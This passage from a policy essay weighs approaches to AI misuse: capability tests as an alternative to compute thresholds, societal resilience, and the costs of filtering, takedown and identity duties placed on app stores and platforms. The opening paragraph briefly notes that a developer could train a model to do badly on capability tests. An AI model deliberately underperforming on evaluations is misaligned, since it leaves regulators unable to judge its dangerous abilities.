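He suggests testing what models can do instead of measuring how much computing power they used. This would catch a small model with dangerous abilities, but a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on the tests, and regulators would have to keep updating the tests. Someone would also have to decide which of the many thousands of small models to test.

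### Making misuse less damaging

Governments can also try to reduce the harm from misuse, whoever is behind it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they favour several kinds of defence. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, and the 2026 paper argues that institutions need serious reform to cope with AI.

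Under the rule of thumb, resilience can cover most routes at once. Suppose 90 percent of a certain kind of fraud passes through bank transfers. If banks delayed large first-time payments and this stopped 15 percent of that fraud, but 10 percent of the stopped fraud resumed elsewhere, the delay would remove about 12 percent of the harm (0.9 × 0.15 × 0.9). A fraudster who switched from a chatbot to a downloaded model would still face the delay.

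This position overlaps with much of the case for regulating large developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan call for massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure if dangerous models spread, and expect defenders to need the strongest models. Society's defences would then depend on the companies Ball and Ramakrishnan want to regulate.

The limits of resilience depend on the harm. Puri points out that someone might design a pathogen with AI much more easily than a government could produce and distribute a vaccine, and that many organisations cannot afford good defences. A bank can delay a transfer, but no comparable step protects a girl whose classmate makes a sexual image of her. Schools can respond better and platforms can remove copies faster, but only after the harm has begun.

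### What duties on intermediaries cost

*Mapping AI Policy* warns that legislators should expect "few free lunches" in AI policy. The 14 percent estimate for app stores counts only the harm the stores would prevent and leaves out the people they would harm by mistake.

Most apps in a store are innocent, so even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a store has a million apps, of which 1,000 can make nudes of real people. A filter that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would flag 900 of the abusive apps and 9,990 innocent ones. If the store removed every flagged app, about 92 percent of the removals would be wrong.

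A store could reduce the errors by checking only apps that edit photographs of people. If there were 20,000 of these, including all 1,000 abusive ones, the same filter would flag 900 abusive apps and 190 innocent ones. But this check would miss nudify apps that pose as language tutors or workout coaches, whose operators put the most effort into deception.

Penalties can encourage excessive removal even without a filter. Under the Take It Down Act, a platform that ignores a valid request risks a penalty of up to $53,088. If the platform thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a request is valid, and expects the full penalty for a mistake, keeping the post has an expected cost of about $531. Most posts earn far less than that, so deleting the post would save money even though the request is probably invalid. Someone could exploit this to remove a rival's lawful picture or a news report.

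Other duties would reduce privacy. Harris suggested that platforms verify that accounts belong to people, with methods ranging from a government ID and a selfie to typing patterns and device identifiers. Accounts that failed verification could still post, but might lose the ability to go viral, run advertisements or contact strangers. This would hinder operators who run hundreds of fake accounts.

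It would also affect people with good reasons to hide, such as a worker exposing an employer or a woman avoiding a violent former partner. Harris wanted some options that would not require personal details, and said the system must not disadvantage any group. But typing patterns and device identifiers can themselves help identify someone, and a platform that collects them may lose them to hackers or have to hand them to a government.

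Tracing a suspicious phone call intrudes less, because investigators ask for records about a call someone has already reported. It can still expose an innocent caller, but it does not require every caller to prove their identity in advance. However, tracing starts only after the call has reached someone.

Compliance also takes a larger share of revenue from small honest firms than from large ones. Spending $50,000 a year on identity checks, records and legal advice would take a quarter of the revenue of a firm that earns $200,000, but only 0.005 percent for a firm that earns $1 billion. A dishonest operator might use a false name and pay nothing. If honest small firms gave up, large companies would gain market share, and Apple and Google would have more power over developers whose apps compete with theirs.

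A store could instead hold back some of a new seller's money, as banks did with high-risk online shops. If a firm earned $10,000 a month and the store withheld 10 percent, the firm would have $6,000 tied up after six months. This could be hard on a new business with wages to pay, but the business would get the money back, while a seller the store removed for abuse could lose it.
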